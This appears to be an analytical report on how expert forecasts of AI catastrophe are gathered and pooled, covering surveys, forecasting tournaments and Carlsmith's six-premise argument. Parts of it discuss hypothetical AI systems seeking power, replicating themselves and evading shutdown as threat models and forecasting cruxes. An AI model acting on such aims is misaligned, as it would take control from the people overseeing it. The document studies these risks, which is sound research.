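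If organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts also gave estimates for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
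| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures can't be pooled with the extinction estimates, because the average of 21.5% and 5%, about 13%, isn't the probability of any event. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population, and an event that kills nobody still counts if it costs enough. Five years is also much shorter than a century or the unlimited future of the general question.

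The two kinds of estimate constrain each other. Extinction by 2030 would involve more than a million deaths, so an expert who assigns 21.5% to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities can't consistently assign a higher probability to extinction by the same route and date. This limit doesn't apply to extinction after 2030, which most of the extinction estimates concern.

The 24 figures also cannot be added up to give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that chance, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Even if a panel agreed on every individual figure, the combined chance could still be anywhere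 in that range.

### Four things mixed into the average

Because 85% of the people contacted did not respond, the survey's figures could differ a good deal from the profession's views. AI Impacts can answer this concern fairly well for the median, because hardly anyone who started the survey dropped out, and respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The mean is more sensitive to nonresponse because it depends on the high answers. But if people who would answer 70% or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, correcting for that would lower the mean only to between 14% and 15%, a smaller change than the one between the general question and the five-outcome question. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting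 methods, suggests that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

A more basic difficulty is that respondents differ in how much they know about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts in machine learning have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. An average gives the same weight to a 1% from someone who has studied the arguments and rejects them as to a 1% from someone who has never heard them. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%. Thinking about it may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

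The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers worlds in which billions of people are alive but no longer in charge. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. The distinction matters a great deal to someone planning shelters or stockpiles, and calling the figure a "risk of extinction" hides it.

The Forecasting Research Institute had a related difficulty when it asked its 2025 panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will pick that scenario may think it has no chance of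 being the panel's most common choice.

The extinction questions don't tell respondents what to assume about future regulation or safety research. Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 20% without strong safeguards and 4% with them. If one thinks strong safeguards are 90% likely and the other thinks they are 10% likely, they will answer 5.6% and 18.4%. Their answers will look like a disagreement about AI, although they disagree only about whether strong safeguards will be adopted. A regulator deciding whether to impose safeguards needs the 20% and 4% figures. The average of the two answers, 12%, already includes the researchers' guesses about what the regulator will do.

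The Delphi study's two scenarios are a clear improvement here, and the drop from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics suggests how much the assumption can matter. However, Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

**Answer format.** Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the most extreme result of this kind in 2023, from an experiment with college graduates. One group gave percentages, and its median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Another group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its median was about 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000 lower.

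Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents' 5% stands for a much smaller number. Someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% is hard to explain this way. People who have thought more about AI risk, and so have presumably seen other examples of rare events, don't give lower figures either. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

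Her last point seems right. A list of freak accidents makes 5% look absurd, just as a box for a percentage makes 1% look like the smallest sensible answer, so neither format is neutral. The experiment also changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell which one mattered. But her argument about rounding only explains why a researcher with a settled belief in a tiny probability wouldn't write 5%. It doesn't cover people who have no settled belief and construct a number when asked, as the graduates seem to have done. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Giving the odds format to a random half of the next sample would test this.

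Livermore's experts had a version of this problem when a questionnaire asked them for a slope and an intercept. Livermore's analysts could discover the mistake because they had an earthquake catalogue to check the answers against.

### Why run them anyway

Surveys are cheap. Paying about 2,000 people $50 each costs $100,000, whereas Livermore's study cost $1.2 million decades earlier. Surveys also reach thousands of researchers, more than any workshop could hold, and AI Impacts can repeat the same questions to track how the answers change.

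Surveys are also good evidence for some claims. Grace points out that people used to assume nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. The survey refutes this even if every figure is several times too high or too low, because a large share of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more under every wording of the question.

Perhaps the greatest attraction of surveys is that no integrator decides whose model deserves less weight. Nobody at AI Impacts could drop an inconvenient respondent the way the Department of Energy dropped Livermore's fifth expert. The organisers still choose whom to invite, how to word the questions and whether to headline the mean or the median, but they make most of these choices before they see any answers, and Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance. The drawback is that nobody examines the answers. A respondent who gives 70% because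 of a mistake about how AI systems work counts as much as one who gives 70% for good reasons, and readers of the published average can't tell how many of each it includes.

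## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the adversarial collaboration that followed

Unlike a survey, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 made its 169 participants defend their forecasts to people who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which ran it, reports that 80 were experts on particular risks and 89 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the incentives to encourage both accurate forecasts and persuasive written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

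The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much, despite months of argument and a reward for persuading.

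Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These ratios suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

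| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI scores on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one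 standard deviation, which was still not enough to beat the trend rule.

Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk, so the scores give no general reason to favor either the high or the low estimates. But most of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone might reasonably give more weight to the group that was less wrong about AI.

The four outcomes in the table were each between two and four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They clearly weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results at once, so we treat them as a single piece of evidence of average strength. Bayes' rule then moves the weights from 50/50 to about 74/26 in the experts' favour, which raises the weighted mean of the two extinction medians from 1.7% to 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, together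 they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts, but the mean would still rise only to 3.0%. In both cases we assume that a group that is better at predicting benchmark scores is also better at predicting extinction.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

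The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to give a probability above 10%. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

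| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political response to AI, as governments and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. It therefore isn't clear that the arguments caused even this small shift. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

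Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations seem to change their beliefs more often than these participants did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But scientists can often run an experiment together, whereas these participants had only each other's reasoning to consider.

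The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how far apart thoughtful people can be, not how far apart the professions are. In the tournament, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was only eight times the superforecasters'.

The way participants were recruited also makes any pooled figure nearly meaningless. The mean of all 22 estimates was 14.5% before the project and 12.1% after it. The highest initial estimate among the sceptics was 3% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 4%, so the initial median of all 22 was 3.5%. By the end, the median was 2.2%.

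### Which questions would close the gap

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's *value of information*, the amount by which a person expects the answer to change their belief. Let $p$ be someone's current probability of catastrophe, $c$ the probability that the crux event happens, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the probabilities of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. Then

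$$\text{VOI} = c\,D(p_1,p) + (1-c)\,D(p_0,p), \qquad D(q,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

For someone who gives catastrophe a probability $p$, a question that settled whether it happens would have the maximum value, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. Dividing a question's value by this maximum gives a percentage that is comparable between people. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI systems will learn to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that would raise their estimate to 28%, and its absence would lower it to 15.7%, the question has 2.1% of the maximum value. For the median participant, the best question reached 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

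A related measure gives the expected change in the disagreement between two people once they learn the answer. The table shows it for the median of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, with each group's median probability that the event will happen:

| Event by 2030, unless stated | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Narrows by 5.4% |
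| A robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | Narrows by 2.8% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | Narrows by 2.1% |
| Developers disable a costly AI system because it sought power | 30% | 5% | Narrows by 2.0% |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days | 17% | 3% | Narrows by 1.6% |
| The computing needed for top performance in a field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | Narrows by 1.4% |
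| The US economy grows by 4% a year | 25% | 10% | Narrows by 0.1% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Widens by 1.6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | Widens by 2.0% |
| World output grows by 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | Widens by 5.3% |
| The US adopts four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | Widens by 7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | Widens by 10.3% |

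The question in the first row was the best crux, but its effect is small and comes mostly from the case where evaluators find nothing. In that case, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely.

These percentages don't measure how much each question matters. If someone's beliefs are consistent, their current estimate already equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates they could hold after learning the answer. Learning whether an event happens can therefore be expected to narrow the percentage-point gap between two people's estimates only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, so that question could not have scored well, yet such a solution would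 lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%. A regulator deciding what research to fund would learn more from that conditional estimate than from the question's rank.

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics' probability that AI would solve one of them by 2030 was twice the concerned group's. The answer should change neither group's forecast of AI catastrophe much, because the median concerned participant expected to put the probability at 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

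The conditional estimates are also open to doubt. One question described two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When they had an hour to consider the same question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered them because of policy news.

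### The gap over a thousand years

The two groups' views look much closer in a survey that covered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of a bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
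| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly. This survey both extended the period and counted more kinds of harm, and the broader list of outcomes accounts for most of the narrowing between the groups. With the deadline still at 2100, the broader list reduces the ratio between the groups' medians from well over 100 to 4.6. Extending the period to 3023 then reduces it to 1.3. The results therefore don't show that the groups agree about the danger and differ only about its timing.

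The groups also had different harms in mind. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. For AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. Someone planning against loss of control would therefore be wrong to take 30% and 40% as near-agreement about that risk.

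Timing accounts for part of the dispute. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely.

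### Which outcome needs the long chain of events

Much of the remaining disagreement concerned what counts as good evidence. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight because they thought past experience was a poor guide to something as new as an AI more capable than people.

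One concerned participant noticed that the two sides often reasoned in the same way from opposite starting points. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If five things have to happen and each has a 60% chance, the probability of all five is about 8%. The probability of extinction is then 8% on the sceptics' assumption and 92% on the concerned participants'. Multiplying probabilities can't settle which outcome requires many things to happen, so that choice has to come from a view of what AI systems will be like by default.

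The groups also trusted different people. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would raise their probability of AI extinction to 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates. That question had no value to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants mostly saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. Even so, there is no agreed authority whose verdict would move both groups.

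### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find better indicators. Each gave a probability that AI would help reduce the world's population below 5,000 by 2100, and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would shift that probability substantially. Some events depended on earlier ones, which produced a branching diagram. The researchers wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk.

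The most informative question, with an average of 6.3% of the maximum value, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic rights by 2030, for example by keeping 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of an election. The best of ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The method seems to find better questions, although the popular ones were easy to beat because people on those websites choose questions that interest them, not for what they indicate about extinction.

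A diagram of the experts' answers implies that extinction would be more than twice as likely if the loss of rights occurred. A reader objected that such a shock might lead governments to act, reducing the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had expected escalating disasters to lower the risk. With so few answers, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

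A conditional tree may look like a seismic logic tree, but its branches are possible events rather than rival models. A single forecaster can supply all the probabilities, and averaging over the branches then just returns that forecaster's original estimate. The tree therefore helps to explain one person's view but can't combine it with an opponent's.

### Arguments without an integrator

In November 2025 the institute launched its newest project, a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, whom it questions about once a month. The institute at first misreported this panel's average answer of 23% as the probability of rapid progress. Frequent questions will build a record of short-range accuracy much faster than a single tournament could, and that record could provide test questions for performance weighting. But the tournament's scores suggest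 that such a record may be of little help in judging who is right about extinction.

None of these projects had an equivalent of the SSHAC process's technical integrator, who evaluates the rival models and takes responsibility for the resulting distribution. In the adversarial collaboration, participants argued for their views and then decided for themselves whether the other side had persuaded them. Moderators kept the discussion constructive and pressed participants to identify cruxes, but did not judge the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues published two medians and a careful account of the reasons behind them. Nobody had to decide how much weight to give the sceptics' claim that killing every human would be very hard, or explain that weight to reviewers.

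Rosenberg and colleagues traced the dispute to four main questions: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. An integrator could use these questions as branching points and the participants' arguments as evidence for weighting the branches. Choosing the integrators would be harder, because each group gave little weight to the judgement of the people the other group trusted most.

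## Carlsmith's six-premise argument and its reviewers: one model, many inputs

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote down his argument as a chain of steps, and a dozen reviewers then assigned their own probabilities to the steps. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration never had to fit their views into a shared chain like this.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seize power from humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe. He defines that loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

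| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
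| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one where somebody builds the system out of curiosity. He considers the figure uncertain. Low inputs give about 1% and high inputs about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but his note on the change gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely.

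He mostly doubts the middle premises. On premise 3, he thinks ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems, and that a system would need a rather specific set of motives to hide its aims until deployment. On premises 4 and 5, he expects smaller accidents to come first and provoke a response, and he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

As of December 2026, events have largely settled the first two premises but left the other four open. AI systems solve mathematics problems that had defeated specialists for decades, find and exploit software flaws, and carry out long tasks as agents, and companies compete fiercely to sell them. It is less clear how well these systems understand what power would do for them. Setting the first two premises to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's original numbers for the rest gives 9.9%. This is only a rough update, since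 he chose 40% for premise 3 partly because researchers might have 50 years to work on the problem.

### Twelve sets of numbers

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review a draft. These are the probabilities given by the reviewers who agreed to publication. Reviewers did not have to calculate their final figures by multiplying their probabilities for the premises.

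| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4–6 together | – | – | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
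| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

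The highest figure is nearly four million times the lowest. To pool them, we treat "above 77%" as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%:

| Reviewers included | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Without the two lowest | 20.1% | 6.25% | 7.4% |
| Without the two highest | 5.9% | 2% | 0.45% |

Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for 70% of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds depends about as heavily on Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread premise 6. Someone who wanted one number from this panel could defend anything from 1% to 17% using the same answers.

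### Where the reviewers part company

Unlike a single survey answer, a product of six probabilities lets us see how much each premise contributes to a disagreement. Kokotajlo's six inputs multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a ratio of about 108. That ratio is the product of the ratios on the individual premises, where Kokotajlo's probability is 5 times Garfinkel's on premise 3, 3.2 times on premise 5, 2.6 times on premise 1, 1.8 times on premise 4, 1.3 times on premise 6 and 1.1 times on premise 2.

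The pattern is much the same across the panel. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise. If we leave out Thorstad, whose answers would dominate the variance, premises 3 and 5 each account for about a quarter of the variance in the logarithms of the other eight reviewers' products. Premise 1 accounts for a fifth and premise 2 for less than 2%. So the reviewers mostly disagree about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, whether people could stop the ones that do, and how soon either kind could be built. Thorstad's estimate is far below Carlsmith's mainly because his probabilities are 400 times lower on premise 3 and 80 times lower on premise 5.

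Now that the question of timing is largely settled, readers can use the breakdown to work out what the reviewers' old estimates imply today, which they couldn't do from a final figure alone. Wallace's 2% comes mostly from a 10% on premise 1, rather than from a belief that AI is fairly safe. If the first two premises are taken as true, Wallace's remaining inputs give 21%, while Garfinkel's give only 1.7%. The average product of the nine complete sets rises from 11% to 20%. Some of the reviewers have surely changed their minds about the later premises since.

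Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters. By May 2023 their medians were 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises, 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three, and 1% overall. They thought dangerous systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but disaster from such systems much less likely. The product of their first three medians is twice his figure for those steps, and the product of their last three is about one-fiftieth of his. Part of the gap concerns values rather than forecasts, because whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe depends on how good a future the AI systems would create, and on what counts as good.

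A few reviewers resisted the division into six premises. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, merged several of them. Wallace and the anonymous computer scientist each left one blank. Kokotajlo answered all six but gave a final figure 50% higher than the product of those answers. Lifland would rather have asked what humanity needs to reach safety, because asking only how catastrophe could happen makes survival look like the default.

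### Does multiplying premises bias the answer?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares thinks the format pushed Carlsmith's estimate down, and calls this the multi-stage fallacy. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%, so an argument with $n$ steps gets a probability near 1 in $2^n$ regardless of its subject. Six steps give 1.6%, three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

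There is nothing wrong with the multiplication. The probability that all six premises are true is exactly

$$P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_6\mid A_1,\dots,A_5)$$

The errors arise when people estimate the later terms without really imagining that the earlier premises have come true. If misaligned AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, safeguards are probably weak, so premise 5 should get a higher probability than it would on its own. Carlsmith accepted this point and told Soares he was thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect it.

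Splitting the argument into more premises could plausibly lower an estimate by a factor of a few, but it can't explain why people answering the same questions differ by factors of thousands. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the format doesn't matter, since he was used to the six-premise version by then and had tried to keep his answers consistent. Soares got 77% from the three premises and 69% from the six, a drop in the direction he predicted but much smaller than the gap between him and Carlsmith. The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is five times the product of their medians, about 0.2%, though a product of medians needn't equal the median of the products even when everyone is consistent.

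Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims do require several things to happen. His example is predicting that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Asking for one overall probability doesn't remove the steps, and makes them easier to forget. In his view, the AI argument has at least two steps, because someone has to build the systems and everyone has to lose power as a result.

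Soares also wants survival broken into steps. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith rightly objects that nearly everything depends on whether humanity needs all three. If humanity still had an even chance when one or more were missing, the chance of survival would be 61%. But the same objection applies to his own premises, since catastrophe can also happen when one of them is false, and he accepts that their product is a lower bound. Soares sensibly suggests writing out both chains and reconciling them, which would take more work than adding or removing premises in one of them.

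### Froolow's simulated forecasters

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow argued that analysts had been summarising the six-premise model badly. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's model but dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that human-level AI would be invented, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that someone deliberately uses to cause extinction.

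Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each question, and multiplies the answers together. After 5,000 rounds, the median risk was just under 3%, the mean was 9.65%, and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. About 5% of the results were at 50% or more. Froolow's headline findings were the 1.6% figure and the claim that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

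The skew is real. One low input makes the product low, and no single high input can make up for it, because multiplying by 100% leaves a number where it was. But simulation can't lower the mean. When the inputs are independent,

$$E[X_1X_2\cdots X_n]=E[X_1]\,E[X_2]\cdots E[X_n]$$

so Froolow could have found the mean by averaging each question and multiplying, and on a reader's prompting did so, getting 9.74%. The lower headline depends on preferring the geometric mean, and that in turn depends on a few very low answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, it rose to about 7%.

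A more serious criticism is that the simulation samples the inputs independently, so most of its forecasters combine answers that no one person gave together. This changes the mean of the product, as it did for the two-expert logic tree. Keeping each respondent's answers together gives a mean of 17.3%, nearly twice the simulated mean. The same happens with Carlsmith's reviewers. Their nine complete sets of answers have an average product of 11.2%, but mixing answers freely across reviewers gives 5.6%.

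Froolow acknowledged correlated answers as the method's biggest weakness, but found only modest correlations between most questions and thought the effect too small to overturn the result. That conclusion is reasonable for the shape of the distribution but less convincing for the mean, where a factor of two is larger than most of the changes people argue about. Carlsmith's exchange with Soares gives a reason to keep each person's answers together. Carlsmith sees little real-world connection between how soon AI arrives and how hard it is to align, but he thinks a pessimist such as Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky could be right about several steps at once.

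The phrase "a world where the risk is below 3%" also treats disagreement among people as if it were uncertainty about the world. As one reader pointed out, a respondent who answers 50% may think survival is a matter of chance, or may be unsure whether alignment is very easy or very hard. Only the second kind of respondent believes that some possible worlds are safe and others dangerous, but both appear as 50% in Froolow's data. Froolow would have had to ask each respondent for a distribution to tell them apart. Some respondents volunteered that their views had two peaks, which one number couldn't express.

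### An adjustable version

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project aimed to map the whole debate, including experts' disagreements about concepts, and to let users change any part of the map. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a working version with about 150 components, centred on Carlsmith's chain. Users move sliders for the six premises, load any reviewer's answers, and set how much each reviewer counts. They can also enter how strongly two kinds of *outside view* support the case for risk. An outside view is an argument from comparable cases, such as the fate of other species once humans became more capable than they were, instead of from causes. A weight of 3 makes Carlsmith's chain count three times as much as the outside views.

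The project's team gives 9.15% as the median among the reviewers, more than three times the median of the reviewers' final figures. The team probably took the median on each premise first and then multiplied. For the nine complete sets of estimates, that method gives 9.6%, while multiplying first and then taking the median gives 3.5%.

The team also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each question, to represent the spread of expert opinion. According to the resulting curve, about 5% of experts would put the risk above 27%. Yet three of the 12 reviewers (25%) put it at 30% or more. Fitting each question separately probably caused the mismatch, because it ignores the tendency of the same few people to be pessimistic on every question.

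The team did not get far with elicitation. It wanted to know what experts meant by their terms before asking for numbers, so it designed an exercise in which an expert sorts cards of AI safety terms into groups and explains the choices. When the team described the exercise, it had tried it only on its own members. The adjustable model relies on numbers Open Philanthropy had already collected. The team says it aims to treat several conflicting models as competing experts, but this version contains one detailed model and two simple outside views.

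It supports the approach by citing a dispute over old oil platforms off the coast of Santa Barbara, in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. That is encouraging evidence for sliders and open assumptions, but those organisations were choosing between ways to decommission known structures, and could presumably agree on what the model should contain.

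### Different inputs and different models

Six probabilities can multiply to any number between 0% and 100%, so every reviewer could have expressed a final figure in Carlsmith's format. But the format can't represent a different account of how the steps connect, and it leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* warns that a narrow definition can lower an estimate just by excluding some risks. Lifland, for example, gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

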